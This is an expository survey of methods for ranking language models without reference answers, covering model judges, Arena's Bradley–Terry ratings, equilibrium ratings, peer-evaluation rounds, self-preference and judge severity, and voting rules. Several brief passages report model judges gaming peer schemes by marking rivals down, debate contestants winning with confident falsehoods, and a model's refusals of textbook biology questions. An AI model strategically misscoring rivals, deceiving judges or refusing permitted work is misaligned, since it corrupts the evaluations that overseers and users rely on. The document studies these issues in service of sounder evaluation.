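# Ranking language models without reference answers: peer evaluation and game-theoretic schemes

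## Ranking models when there is no answer key

Evaluators usually test language models by asking every model the same questions, comparing each response with a stored correct answer (the reference answer) and reporting the share that match. This method works well for arithmetic, multiple-choice questions and code that must pass a test, but badly for good writing, advice and long arguments, which people often want from models. Researchers have therefore developed ways to rank models without reference answers. Some of these rely on people or other models to compare the responses. Others treat the evaluation as a game in the mathematical sense and take the ranking from the game's solution.

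Suppose that six models each write a short story about a lighthouse keeper who receives a letter meant for somebody else. An evaluator could choose one admired story as the reference answer and measure how closely each new story resembles it. The long-established measures BLEU and ROUGE do roughly this by counting the words and phrases that a text shares with a reference. But a good story that took the letter in an unexpected direction would score badly because it shared few phrases with the reference, while a clumsy paraphrase of the reference would score near the top. *LitBench* (Fein, Russo and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark for judges of creative writing, attributes the difficulty to the task, since authors who start from one prompt may write "different yet equally valid stories". *Beyond Correctness* (2025), a study of writing preferences across cultures, also concludes that BLEU and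 ROUGE fail for open-ended text. Adding more references would not help much, because nobody can list the good stories in advance.

### Judges, peers and arenas

The evaluator can still ask which of two stories is better. The person or other model that answers is called the judge, and a verdict on two responses at a time is called a pairwise comparison. *Automated Creativity Evaluation for Large Language Models* (2025) gives a typical instruction for a model judge. The model must act as an experienced and impartial literary critic, read Story A and Story B, reason in short phrases and finish with one of five verdicts, from "A significantly better" through a tie to "B significantly better".

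Marks out of ten are hard to compare across readers, because one may give a seven to an answer that another would give a nine. For this reason, Chiang, Zheng and colleagues (2024) use pairwise votes in *Chatbot Arena*. They argue that it is hard to hold a large crowd to one grading standard, and much easier to ask each person for a preference.

Six stories make fifteen pairs. In peer evaluation, the six models also act as the judges, so one prompt yields ninety verdicts, or sixty if no model may judge a pair that contains its own story. The exclusion is meant to limit self-preference, the tendency of models to rate their own responses higher than others do.

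Model judges are cheap to run, but they are not very reliable on fiction. Fein and colleagues tested them on 2,480 pairs of human-written stories from a Reddit forum, counting the story with more upvotes as the better one. The best off-the-shelf judge, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, agreed with readers 73% of the time. Small open models agreed 56 to 60% of the time, where chance would give 50%, and models trained on 43,827 further pairs reached 78%. *Beyond Correctness* objects that upvotes mix preference with popularity and timing. Fein and colleagues had partly addressed this by keeping only pairs in which the winning story was posted later, so that more time on display could not explain its lead. But when *Beyond Correctness* removed objective differences between texts and left only matters of taste, models that excelled on standard preference tests fell to 52.7% accuracy. All these figures come from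 models of 2025 or earlier, and stronger judges now exist.

In an arena, members of the public judge the responses instead of a model. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (2026) describes how a vote works on the best-known site, Chatbot Arena, now called Arena. A visitor types any prompt and sees side-by-side responses from two models, which the site picks and labels "Model A" and "Model B". The visitor can continue the conversation before favoring A, favoring B, calling a tie or rejecting both. The site reveals the models' names only after the vote. It opened in the spring of 2023, and *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025), a critical study of the site, put the total at over 3 million votes.

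### Turning votes into ratings

A heap of votes is not yet a ranking, since no two models face the same opponents equally often. The usual remedy is the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952. Each model m gets one number, ξ(m), and the probability that A beats B depends only on the difference between their numbers:

$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{\,\xi_B - \xi_A}}$$

A computer then searches for the numbers that make the recorded votes most probable. Adding the same amount to every model's number does not change those probabilities, so the scale's zero point is arbitrary.

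Arenas publish the numbers in the units of Elo ratings, which come from chess:

$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{(R_B - R_A)/400}}$$

This is the same curve on a different scale, where one unit of ξ equals 400/ln 10, or about 174, Elo points. With a lead of 100 points, the exponent is −0.25, ten to that power is about 0.56, and 1/1.56 gives a win rate of about 64%. A lead of 200 points gives 76%, and a lead of 400 gives odds of ten to one. Conversely, if A wins 64 of 100 votes against B and there are no other models, the fitted gap is 100 points.

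The Elo system proper also updates ratings after each game. A's rating moves by K × (result − expected result), where a win counts 1, a tie one half and a loss 0, and K sets the step size. If K is 32, a favorite with a 100-point lead gains about 11.5 points for a win and loses about 20.5 for a defeat. Recent games therefore count more than old ones, which makes sense for a chess player who improves. *Chatbot Arena* (2023), an update from LMSYS, which then ran the site, explains why the site dropped this procedure in December of that year. Most models do not change after release, and the site has the full history of votes, so it can fit ratings to all the votes at once and ignore their order. Ties still count as half a win and half a loss. Arena's *FAQ* confirms that the site uses Bradley–Terry today.

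It is not always safe to assume that a model stays the same. When LMSYS separated two versions of GPT-4 that it had previously pooled, the March 2023 version was rated 1201 and the June version 1152, a gap that corresponds to an expected win rate of 57% for the March version. LMSYS could not tell whether the model had become worse in voters' judgment or the voters and opponents had changed.

Small gaps in score mean little in any case. IT之家's *AI大模型周榜* (2026), a Chinese report on Arena's overall table for November 16–22, 2026, lists Google's Gemini 4 Carbon first with 1527 ± 10 points and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 tenth with 1501 ± 4. A 26-point lead corresponds to a win rate of about 54% for Gemini against Claude. Chiang and colleagues proposed a cautious ranking rule for such uncertainty, in which a model's rank is one plus the number of models whose whole error range lies above its own.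 Under that rule, the top four models in the November table would share first place.

A single rating per model can also lose information in the votes. Suppose A beats B in 64% of votes, B beats C in 64%, and C beats A in 64%. The best-fitting ratings are then equal, so the formula predicts 50% for every pair instead of 64%. The ratings also average over prompts, so a model's rating rises if it wins on the most common kind of prompt, even if it loses on the rest. This weakness is a main reason some researchers have turned to game theory.

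### A game between models and prompts

In game theory, a game consists of players, the choices open to each, and a payoff table that lists what each player receives for every combination of choices. To evaluate language models, one player chooses a model and the other chooses a prompt. In the invented table below, 100 readers compare the chosen model's response with a fixed third model's, and each cell gives the number who prefer the chosen model. The model player gains that number of points and the prompt player loses the same number.

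| | Story prompt | Summary prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Model A | 70 | 40 |
| Model B | 40 | 60 |

If the model player always picks A, the prompt player does best by choosing the summary, where A scores only 40. The model player would then switch to B, which scores 60. Against B, the prompt player prefers the story, which makes A the better choice again. For any fixed pair of choices, one player would do better by switching.

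If both players choose at random with the right probabilities, neither can gain by changing its choice. Suppose the model player picks A with probability 0.4 and B with probability 0.6, and the prompt player picks the story with probability 0.4 and the summary with probability 0.6. Model A then earns 0.4 × 70 + 0.6 × 40 = 52 on average, and model B earns 0.4 × 40 + 0.6 × 60 = 52, so the model player gains nothing by favoring either. The prompt player likewise loses 52 on average whichever prompt it picks. A Nash equilibrium, called an equilibrium here, is a pattern of choices in which no player can gain by changing only its own choice.

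A plain average over the prompts puts A ahead, 55 to 50, but the models tie at 52 at the equilibrium because the prompt player puts more weight on the summary, where A is weak. The average is useful to someone who expects equal numbers of stories and summaries, while the equilibrium shows how the models perform on prompts chosen to expose their weaknesses.

Some games have more than one equilibrium. *Re-evaluating Open-Ended Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Liu, Gemp and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of driving, where everyone keeping left is one equilibrium and everyone keeping right is another. With two players whose gains and losses cancel, as in the table above, the choice of equilibrium matters little because each guarantees a player the same result. With three or more players, the choice can change the ratings, so a rating method needs a rule for picking an equilibrium.

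### Four meanings of "game-theoretic evaluation"

The literature uses this phrase for four practices that share a vocabulary and not much else.

In *LLMs Judge Themselves* (Gao, Liu and colleagues, 2026), six models rank one another's anonymous responses, and voting rules combine the rankings into one. This is game-theoretic only in the broad sense that game theory studies how groups reach decisions. The rules don't reward judges for ranking sincerely. Even if a rule is mathematically sound, a judge may still pull down its closest rival by ranking it last.

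Elsewhere the phrase refers to contests in which the models do play against each other. Two models may argue opposite sides of a question before a judge, or bid in an auction, and the results determine their ranking. This gives models an incentive to do whatever wins, which in a debate may be a true argument or a confident false one that the judge fails to catch.

Another use of game theory is to compute ratings at an equilibrium of a payoff table, as in the example of the story and the summary. Liu and colleagues use a game with three players, two of which choose models and one of which chooses a prompt. They design the ratings so that adding an exact copy of a prompt or model doesn't change them (clone invariance). The players exist only in the calculation, and no language model decides anything. The main risk is that a biased table produces biased ratings, even if the equilibrium is computed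 correctly. Liu and colleagues had a single Gemini model supply the preferences, and they caution that self-preference may have affected the results.

Only the remaining practice is designed to reward honest reporting. It uses scoring rules that give a participant the highest score for answering honestly, provided that the others are honest too. Such a scheme is called incentive compatible, meaning that honest reporting is an equilibrium. *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision* (Qiu, Carroll and Allen, 2026) applies one such scheme, peer prediction, to language models. Peer prediction scores an answer by how much it helps to predict other participants' answers. The paper states a theorem that honesty is an equilibrium and that no other equilibrium gives any participant a higher average score. The theorem assumes that all participants start with the same beliefs about how everyone's answers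 are related. Qiu and colleagues call this assumption unrealistic and prove a weaker, approximate version of the theorem for large and varied groups. Voting rules, contests and equilibrium ratings lack even a conditional guarantee of this kind, and participants can game them even where the mathematics is sound.

### What an evaluator has to decide

Whichever scheme an evaluator prefers, the same decisions come up, and in a fairly fixed order.

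The evaluator must first decide where the prompts come from. A fixed list is easy to reuse but may leak into the models' training data. An arena uses whatever visitors type, which keeps the prompts fresh but gives the evaluator no control over their mix. In Chatbot Arena's first nine months, 77% of the conversations were in English and 5% in Chinese. The models can also write the prompts.

The choice of judges can also reverse a result. *The Reader is the Metric* (2025) collects studies of machine-written fiction that reached conflicting conclusions. In one, critics ranked the novelist Patricio Pron's stories above GPT-4's. In others, readers showed little preference between human and machine writing. The studies disagree partly because experts and ordinary readers value different features of a text, so which story is better depends on which readers the evaluator picks.

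A scheme must then combine the judgments into one ranking, using Bradley–Terry ratings, a voting rule or an equilibrium, and weight the judges equally or unequally. This is the most mathematical of the decisions and takes up most of the pages in papers.

The evaluator should next ask what participants gain by cheating. They may gain nothing in a private comparison of six short stories, but the market for evaluation suggests that they gain a lot on a public leaderboard. Constantin (2026), in *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses*, reported that every major AI laboratory uses the site and that its paid evaluation service had reached $100 million in annualized revenue. A developer whose model is on a panel of judges has a stake in that model's verdicts as well as its stories.

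Last, the evaluator needs to check the resulting ranking, and without reference answers there is no obvious standard to check it against. Evaluators commonly compare it with an arena's ranking, although IT之家 notes that an arena's ranking reflects users' subjective preferences, not absolute ability. Gao and colleagues made this comparison and found that their peer rankings agreed most with the human votes on tasks such as mathematics, where reference answers already exist. Agreement was weaker and less consistent on creative writing.

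## Setting up a round in which models ask, answer and judge

The organizer of a peer-evaluation round has to make a series of setup decisions, several of which can change a model's score by more than the gap between adjacent models in the ranking.

In *PeerRank* (Margalit, Avram and colleagues, 2026), twelve commercial models wrote 420 questions, answered all of them and scored all the answers, without human help or reference answers. The team posted the scheme in February 2026 and later renamed it Agents-as-Peers.

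### Choosing the pool

The twelve models came from nine developers. There were two each from OpenAI (GPT-5.2 and GPT-5 mini), Anthropic (Claude Opus 4.5 and Sonnet 4.5) and Google (Gemini 3 Pro and Flash). The other six were Mistral Large, Llama 4 Maverick, Kimi K2.5, DeepSeek Chat, Grok 4.1 Fast and Sonar Pro. A broad pool keeps one developer's preferences from deciding the ranking, which matters because models from the same family may share errors as well as a style. Margalit and colleagues warn against comparing scores from runs with different pools, because a uniformly weak pool could give itself high marks.

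An organizer can let a model compete without letting it judge, which makes sense if the model hardly distinguishes good work from bad. *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models as judges of story plans. Two of them, Llama 4 Maverick and Mistral Large 3, gave at least 81% of their marks on two adjacent points of a seven-point scale. Such judges add very little to a ranking, yet in Agents-as-Peers every competitor judged, and their judgments had equal weight.

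### Writing the questions

Questions from people reflect what people need, but somebody has to collect and clean them. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues, 2026) used 620 questions that practicing US physicians had submitted to the medical platform OpenEvidence.

Models can write questions at little cost and produce new ones each time. Agents-as-Peers asked each model for 35 "diverse questions for testing AI capabilities" in five categories: factual knowledge, reasoning, current events, creative tasks and practical advice. Nobody filtered the questions or removed duplicates. The factual and reasoning questions were mostly easy, with high marks and little disagreement among judges, so they did little to distinguish the models. Current events produced most of the hard and disputed questions.

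A more demanding prompt can produce harder questions. In *League of LLMs* (2025, published in 2026 by the computational linguistics conference ACL), Guo, Xie and colleagues ran eight models through rounds in mathematics and programming. For mathematics, each model in turn had to pick one of the hardest problems it could recall, extract the underlying principle, build a new problem on it and write a solution. Gemini 2.5 Pro produced a question about an infinite series based on the digits of numbers in base 3, and most of the other models got it wrong.

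In Agents-as-Peers, each model answered its own questions as well as those written by other models. On average, peers scored a model's answers to its own questions only 0.039 points higher on a ten-point scale, but the difference was larger for some models. Gemini 3 Pro scored 0.41 points higher on its own questions, and Grok scored 0.47 points lower. These figures don't isolate the benefit of writing the questions, because a model that writes unusually hard questions will score lower on them, as will the other models. A fairer test would subtract the other models' scores on the same questions.

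In League of LLMs, a model doesn't answer the question it wrote. This removes the advantage a model would have on its own question, but can reward it for writing a hard one. Suppose eight equally able models each write one question. Every answer to seven of the questions scores 80 out of 100, and every answer to the eighth scores 50. The model that wrote the hard question answers only the seven easier ones and averages 80. Each of the others averages (6 × 80 + 50)/7, or about 75.7, which is more than four points lower even though its answers are no worse.

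Guo and colleagues scored programming answers out of 100, so a model's score depended on how hard the questions were. o3-mini was the second-best solver but wrote some of the easiest questions, which gave its rivals points that it could not earn itself. For mathematics, judges ranked the answers, with six points for first place down to none for seventh, so a hard question didn't lower every model's points.

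### Collecting the answers

All models should answer under the same conditions, including a length limit. Ansari and colleagues found that an answer twice as long ranked 1.31 places higher out of eight on average, after controlling for which model wrote it. Agents-as-Peers capped answers at 200 words.

The round also needs a rule for web access. In Agents-as-Peers, all models received text from the same outside search service for current-events questions, but no search results for the other four categories. Judges never received search results, so that they would grade only the submitted answer and not their own findings. However, a judge may then be unable to check a correct statement about last week's news.

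A round also needs a rule for scoring blank answers. *Claude Fable 5 beat everyone and lost* (2026), a promotional blog post from the company behind the scheme, describes a smaller run with four models and 80 questions. Claude Fable 5 returned four blank answers, apparently safety refusals, all to textbook biology questions. The judges gave each about 1 out of 10. Fable finished third with an average of 8.38, but without the blanks it would have averaged about 8.77 and come first. Someone choosing a model for biology lessons should count the blanks, but it would be better to report them separately when comparing writing quality.

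### Hiding names and shuffling the order

Judges may be influenced by a model's name or an answer's position in the list. Agents-as-Peers therefore repeated the judging under three regimes, each with 12 × 11 × 420 = 55,440 possible scores, excluding self-scores.

| Regime | Model names | Order of answers | Use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shuffle only | visible | random | compare with baseline for the effect of names |
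| Blind only | hidden | fixed | compare with baseline for the effect of order |
| Shuffle and blind | hidden | random | baseline and final ranking |

Better-known models tended to score higher when judges could see their names. When the answers appeared in a fixed order, the first gained 0.39 points and the ninth lost 0.12. The order effect is uncertain because a fixed order always puts the same model first, so part of the gain may be due to that model rather than its position. Shuffling the answers still makes sense because it takes almost no effort, and Ansari and colleagues did it separately for every judge and question.

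Other experiments show that labels can change scores substantially. In *Quantifying Label-Induced Bias in Large Language Model Self- and Cross-Evaluations* (2025), Claude's score fell from 60% under its true name to 18.48% when it was labeled "Gemini". Instead of using brand names, Chae and colleagues told judges, sometimes falsely, that a story plan was either "your own selection" or came from "another language model". The "your own selection" label raised scores by 0.43 points on the seven-point scale, regardless of the plan's true source.

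A result from Ansari and colleagues seems to contradict this. Their judges favored their own answers slightly less, by 0.09 places, when names were shown. The labels may explain the difference, since a judge might not recognize "gpt-5.6-sol" as its own name, whereas "your own selection" is unambiguous. Hiding names is still sensible, but it won't remove a preference that comes from the text of the answers.

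### Scores, rankings and reference answers

Judges in Agents-as-Peers see all the answers to a question at once. They give each answer a whole-number score from 1 to 10 and a reason of 8 to 20 words. They are told to put correctness ahead of eloquence and, for creative questions, to judge how well the answer follows the instructions, how coherent it is and how well it serves the user.

Scores show how far apart the answers are, but judges use the scale differently. Rankings avoid that problem but treat a narrow win the same as a wide one. An organizer can collect both in one call, as Ansari and colleagues did. Their lowest-ranked model still received about 66% of the available marks, so the scores alone made the models look closer than the rankings did. Margalit and colleagues converted their scores into pairwise wins and computed Elo ratings as a check. They describe the score and Elo orders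 as essentially the same, but the rank correlation was 0.755, low enough that several models could have changed places.

In League of LLMs, unlike in Agents-as-Peers, judges by default see a reference answer written by the question's author and are instructed to mark against it. The scheme therefore needs no outside answer key, but it still uses reference answers. At least three people also checked every question and solution. When Guo and colleagues removed the reference from the judges' instructions, individual scores changed but the rankings stayed "largely consistent". The paper gives no figures for this. The test covered mathematics and programming, where a strong judge can often work out the answer. We can infer little from it about stories or advice, where Guo and colleagues expect references to help less.

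Their headline result, a "top-k consistency" of 70.7%, also needs careful interpretation. It is the average overlap between lists of the top four models in mathematics, over five runs. Two random lists of four out of eight models would overlap by 50% on average. For first place alone the figure was 43.3%, against 12.5% by chance. The measure probably compares individual judges' lists, not the final rankings, because Gemini 2.5 Pro is very unlikely to have lost first place in most runs. It led the final mathematics table by almost a full point, and its score varied between runs by only about 0.4.

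### Setting self-scores aside

Agents-as-Peers collects self-scores but leaves them out of the ranking, and League of LLMs doesn't ask for them.

To measure self-preference, one has to separate it from quality, since a model may prefer its own answer because the answer is better. Ansari and colleagues keep the answer fixed and change the judge. If J judges rank the answers and r(k) is the place that judge k gives to model j's answer, then

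$$\text{bias}_j = \frac{1}{J-1}\sum_{k \neq j} r(k) \; - \; r(j)$$

If the other judges put an answer fifth on average and its author puts it third, the bias is +2. Across eight models and 620 medical questions, with names hidden, the average was +1.22 places, and all eight judges favored themselves. Two other measures gave quite different pictures:

| Judge | Places gained | Extra marks (0–5 scale) | Comparisons won by own answer |
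|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | +2.94 | +0.32 | 89.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | +2.22 | −0.75 | 93.7% |
| Claude Opus 5 | +0.97 | +0.02 | 99.4% |
| Qwen 3.5 122B | +0.73 | +0.64 | 30.2% |

GPT-5.6 Terra gave its own answers lower marks than the other judges did but still ranked them near the top, which is consistent with strict marking overall. Qwen judged its own answers more favorably than the other judges did, but they still usually lost when it was the judge. Claude Opus 5 nearly always ranked itself first, while the other judges placed it about second on average. It could not have gained much more than one place, so its +0.97 is close to the maximum and hard to compare with the figures for weaker models.

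Researchers disagree about what such numbers mean. Chae and colleagues ran a blind test in which models chose 20 story elements from a list of 200 ready-made sentences, so that the wording could not reveal which model had made a selection. Seven of ten judges scored their own selections higher on average. After adjusting for the quality of the selections and the strictness of the judges, and excluding two judges that barely used the scale, the researchers found a difference of 0.003 points. The two studies probably differ because judges respond to their own wording and style, which were present in the medical answers but not in the story plans. *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) is consistent with this explanation. On a coding benchmark, its measure of self-preference, where 1 means none, reached 1.88 for outputs that the judge recognized as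 its own.

*Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) also objects that a model with a false belief will write it into its answer and then approve it as a judge, even if it doesn't favor its own answers. The paper therefore compares how a judge treats its own wrong answer with how it treats a wrong answer from an equally capable model. According to Chae and colleagues, this work attributes almost 90% of measured self-preference to judges' uncertainty on hard questions. Ansari and colleagues' measure would count the false belief as bias. The remedy for someone organizing a round is the same either way, because the self-score adds little independent information.

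Margalit and colleagues compared how well self-scores and peer scores track accuracy. On 264 questions from TruthfulQA, which tests for common misconceptions and has an answer key, the peer scores correlated with accuracy at 0.904 and the self-scores at 0.538. On the harder questions of GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the correlation for peer scores was 0.873. The TruthfulQA comparison somewhat overstates the harm from self-preference, because each peer score averages eleven judges, while each self-score comes from one judge and is affected by how strict that judge is. Gao and colleagues also compare self-ranking with peer ranking, but they use voting rules to do it.

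### Strict and lenient judges

Strictness, or severity, is a judge's habit of scoring everyone low. Zhu, Tieleman and colleagues (2026) measured it in *CyclicJudge* with five models that judged one another on MT-Bench, a set of 80 two-part questions whose answers are scored from 1 to 10. Qwen 2.5 7B gave its own answers an average of 8.02, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave them 5.99. Qwen tied for first place by its own scores but came last by the whole panel's.

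The authors treat a score as the sum of the model's average, the difficulty of the question, chance variation between a model's answers, the judge's offset from the panel average, and remaining noise. With n questions, m answers per question and K judges drawn from a panel of P, the variance of a model's final score is

$$\frac{\sigma^2_{\text{question}}}{n} + \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{answer}}}{nm} + \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{noise}}}{nmK} + \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{judge}}}{K}\cdot\frac{P-K}{P-1}$$

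Adding questions shrinks the first three terms but not the last, the judge term. For GPT-5.2, with 80 questions, one answer to each and one judge, the first three terms add up to about 0.016 and the judge term is 0.339, so the choice of judge accounts for about 95% of the variance. Across the five models, the judge variance ranged from 0.34 to 0.95, so a typical judge differed from the panel average by between 0.6 and 1 point.

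A judge's severity can change between benchmarks, so it has to be measured on each one. Gemini 3 Flash was the most lenient judge on MT-Bench and one of the harshest on MindEval, a test of mental health support.

If every judge marks every answer, the offsets average to zero, but that takes five times as many calls as using a single judge. Zhu and colleagues instead rotate the judges, so that judge 1 marks the first question, judge 2 the second, and so on, until each of the five has marked 16 of the 80. Each model then gets the same mix of strict and lenient judges, with no more calls than a single judge would need. The questions need shuffling first, or one judge might get all the mathematics.

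Each method was given five judge calls per question and assessed by how often its top model differed from the full panel's choice. One fixed judge differed in 51% of trials, a random judge for each answer in 33%, all five judges on a single answer in 27%, and rotation over five separate answers in 20%. Rotation does better here than using all five judges on one answer because it samples more answers for the same number of calls. On MindEval, by contrast, all three multi-judge methods found the panel's winner every time. Agreement with the full panel doesn't prove that a choice is right, since rotation won't correct a bias that all five judges share, such as a preference for long answers.

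Leaving out self-scores in a peer round lets differences in the judges' severity affect the ranking again. Suppose five models act as judges, with offsets of +0.8, +0.2, 0, −0.3 and −0.7, which sum to zero. The most lenient model receives marks only from the other four, whose offsets average −0.2, while the strictest receives marks from four judges whose offsets average about +0.18. The strictest model therefore scores almost 0.4 points higher than the most lenient, even if their answers are equally good. A model that marked its rivals down on purpose would benefit in the same way.

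Differences in strictness between judges matter when scores are close. *Opus 5 won. Fable 5 forfeited* (2026), from the company behind Agents-as-Peers, reports a five-model run in July 2026 in which the judges' average marks differed by up to 0.89 points, while only 0.19 separated second place from fourth. Claude Opus 5 was the strictest judge and also won, but its lead of 0.70 was too large for differences in strictness to explain. Margalit and colleagues also found that better models mark more strictly, with a correlation of −0.755, and suggest that they apply tighter standards. Part of this pattern comes from the design, because models do not mark their own answers. A strict judge's own answers therefore avoid its low marks, and the best model never marks the best answers.

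The organizer can correct for this by jointly estimating a quality score for each model and an offset for each judge from all the marks. The correction also matters for measuring self-preference. In the July run, GPT-5.6 gave itself 9.29, while its peers gave it 7.98. But it also gave the other models 8.29 on average, compared with about 7.95 from the panel, so roughly a third of a point of that gap looks like lenient marking in general rather than self-preference.

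### What a round costs

If M models answer the same N questions and each model scores every answer, including its own, the round produces N × M² scores. Without self-scores, the total is N × M × (M − 1). Agents-as-Peers uses 420 questions and 12 models, which gives 420 × 12² = 60,480 scores per regime and 181,440 for all three regimes.

If each model writes n questions, N equals n × M and the total becomes n × M³. Doubling the pool to 24 models at 35 questions each would raise the count per regime to 483,840, eight times as many. Pairwise comparisons require more verdicts for the same pool of models. Twelve answers make 66 pairs, so twelve judges and 420 questions would need 332,640 verdicts.

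The number of calls grows more slowly, because a judge can mark all the answers to a question in one call. That takes N × M calls, or 5,040 per regime for Agents-as-Peers, although each call has to hold twelve answers. Judging still took 562 of the run's 599 minutes. Rotating the judges, with one per question, would take only 420 calls, but each model would then lack usable marks on the roughly 35 questions it judged itself.

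A round costs little when the pool is small. Guo and colleagues paid about $1.87 for a complete mathematics run and $3.29 for programming, with eight questions and 392 scores in each. They also recomputed the rankings from random samples of the pairwise comparisons. With 30% of the comparisons, the mathematics ranking was the same as the full one, and the programming ranking correlated with the full one at 0.93.

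## Combining the judges' rankings with voting rules

Once the judges have ranked the answers to a question, the organizer has to combine their rankings into one. Researchers have done this with rules that voting theorists devised for elections, treating models as candidates and judges as voters. Different rules can produce different winners from the same rankings.

### Four rules, one set of rankings

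Suppose five judges rank three stories, written by models A, B and C. Three judges give the order A, B, C, and the other two give B, C, A.

With three models, Borda count awards 2 points for a first place, 1 for a second and none for a last. A gets 3 × 2 = 6 points, B gets 3 × 1 + 2 × 2 = 7, and C gets 2, so the ranking is B, A, C. Sorting the models by average place gives the same order, because a model loses one point for each place it drops. A Bradley–Terry fit also gives the same order if the judges compare every pair equally often.

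Copeland's method gives a model a point for each rival that a majority of judges rank below it and subtracts a point for each rival that a majority rank above it. Here A beats both B and C by 3 votes to 2, and B beats C by 5 to 0, so A scores +2, B scores 0 and C scores −2. A 5–0 win counts the same as a 3–2 win. *UvA-MT's Participation in the WMT26 General Translation Shared Task* (2026) traces the idea to Ramon Llull in the thirteenth century and describes an entry in a machine translation competition. The entrants had language models compare every pair of candidate translations, in both orders to offset position bias, and scored each candidate by its wins minus its losses.

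Instant-runoff voting counts only first places. It removes the model with the fewest, ranks it below the remaining models and transfers each of its votes to the next model on that judge's list. C has no first places and is removed first. A then beats B by 3 to 2, so the order is A, B, C.

Kemeny–Young looks for the order that contradicts the judges least. It compares each possible order σ with each judge's ranking π and counts the pairs of models that the two put in opposite order, a number known as the Kendall–tau distance D. It returns the order with the smallest total:

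$$\hat{\sigma} = \arg\min_{\sigma} \sum_{j} D(\sigma, \pi_j)$$

| Order | Disagreements with the three A, B, C judges | Disagreements with the two B, C, A judges | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 0 | 4 | 4 |
| B, A, C | 3 | 2 | 5 |
| B, C, A | 6 | 0 | 6 |
| A, C, B | 3 | 6 | 9 |
| C, A, B | 6 | 4 | 10 |
| C, B, A | 9 | 2 | 11 |

Kemeny–Young therefore returns A, B, C, with 4 disagreements against 5 for the Borda order.

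A majority of judges prefer A to each of its rivals, which is the argument for ranking it first. Voting theorists call such a candidate a Condorcet winner, and Copeland's method and Kemeny–Young always put it first. Borda count also takes into account that two judges put A last while none put B last, which favors B. But B's win depends on C, which no judge thinks is best. If C withdraws, A beats B by 3 points to 2. Under Borda count, adding or removing a weak model will sometimes reorder the strong ones.

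Instant-runoff voting can fail in a different way, by ranking last a model that beats every rival head to head. Suppose two judges rank three models A, B, C, two rank them C, B, A, and one ranks them B, A, C. B beats each rival by 3 to 2 and is first or second on every list. But it has only one first place, so the rule eliminates it first and ranks it last.

### Cycles

Majority preferences don't always form a consistent order. If one judge ranks A > B > C, another B > C > A, and a third C > A > B, then A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A, each by 2 to 1. Borda count gives every model 3 points, Copeland's method gives every model 0, and under Kemeny–Young the three judges' rankings tie with 4 pairwise disagreements each.

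If the majorities differ in size, Kemeny–Young can break the cycle. Suppose three judges give the first of those rankings, two give the second and two give the third. A now beats B by 5 to 2, B beats C by 5 to 2, and C beats A by 4 to 3. Any ranking must contradict at least one of these majorities. The Kemeny–Young ranking is A, B, C, which contradicts only the narrowest. Copeland's method still gives a three-way tie. *Kemeny Rank Aggregation is NP-Hard for Three Voters* (Peters, 2026) describes the general case as a diagram with an arrow from the winner of each pair to the loser, weighted by the winner's margin. The task is to remove every cycle by reversing arrows with the smallest possible total weight.

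Majority preferences can't form a cycle if more than two thirds of the judges agree on every pair of models. A single judge's ranking can match at most two of the three results in a cycle such as A over B, B over C and C over A, so average support for the three can't exceed two thirds. *The Complexity of Kemeny Aggregation with Three Rankings* (Madarasi, 2026) uses this classical fact to show that Kemeny–Young is easy to compute when every majority exceeds two thirds. Sorting the models by head-to-head results then gives the only optimal ranking. With six judges, this requires a majority of at least 5–1 on every pair. If six judges split 3–3 on a pair, several rankings may tie for best, so the organizer needs a tie-breaking rule.

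### The cost of an exact answer

Trying every order is practical only for a small pool. Six models have 720 possible orders, twelve have about 479 million, and twenty have about 2.4 quintillion. Better algorithms avoid most of this work by solving the problem one set of models at a time. They can do this because the best order for a given set in the top places doesn't depend on how the remaining models are ordered below it. Twelve models have only 4,096 such sets and twenty have about a million, but a hundred have more than 10³⁰.

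No known algorithm avoids this kind of growth in every case. Kemeny–Young is NP-hard, which means that a method whose running time grew only as a fixed power of the number of models would also yield such methods for a large class of problems that most computer scientists believe have none. The problem is easy with two judges, because either judge's own ranking is optimal, but Peters proved in July 2026 that it is NP-hard with three, which had been an open question for 25 years. OpenAI's GPT 5.6 Sol Ultra found the central construction in Peters's proof, and Madarasi proved the same result independently.

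These results concern the worst case. *Fixed-Parameter Algorithms for Computing Kemeny Scores* (Bredereck, 2010) describes exact methods that remain feasible when there are few candidates or when the input rankings are similar. Exact computation is therefore feasible for a peer round with six or twelve models. A leaderboard with a hundred models would probably need an approximation unless its judges mostly agreed.

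### Voting as estimation

*Common Voting Rules as Maximum Likelihood Estimators* (Conitzer and Sandholm, 2012) distinguishes two purposes of voting: finding a compromise between people who want different things, and estimating a true order from judgments that contain errors.

Kemeny–Young has a justification of the second kind. Condorcet began it in the eighteenth century, and the economist Peyton Young completed it two hundred years later. Suppose each judge orders any pair correctly with the same probability p, above one half, and all errors are independent. Then the true order most likely to have produced the rankings is the one with the fewest disagreements. In the first example, five judges and three pairs make 15 verdicts. The order A, B, C agrees with 11 of them, and B, A, C agrees with 10. If p is 0.7, the judges' rankings are 0.7/0.3, or about 2.3, times as likely under the first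 order as under the second.

Borda count picks the most likely winner under a different assumption, that each step down a judge's ranking halves the chance that the judge will put the best model there. So the choice of rule depends partly on the mistakes judges tend to make. With short stories, there may be no true order, and an organizer may want a compromise between tastes instead.

Both derivations need judges whose errors are independent, which language models lack. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven families label how pairs of sentences relate, with the majority label from 100 people as the standard. If k judges' errors have an average correlation of φ, their votes are worth about

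$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{k}{1 + (k-1)\varphi}$$

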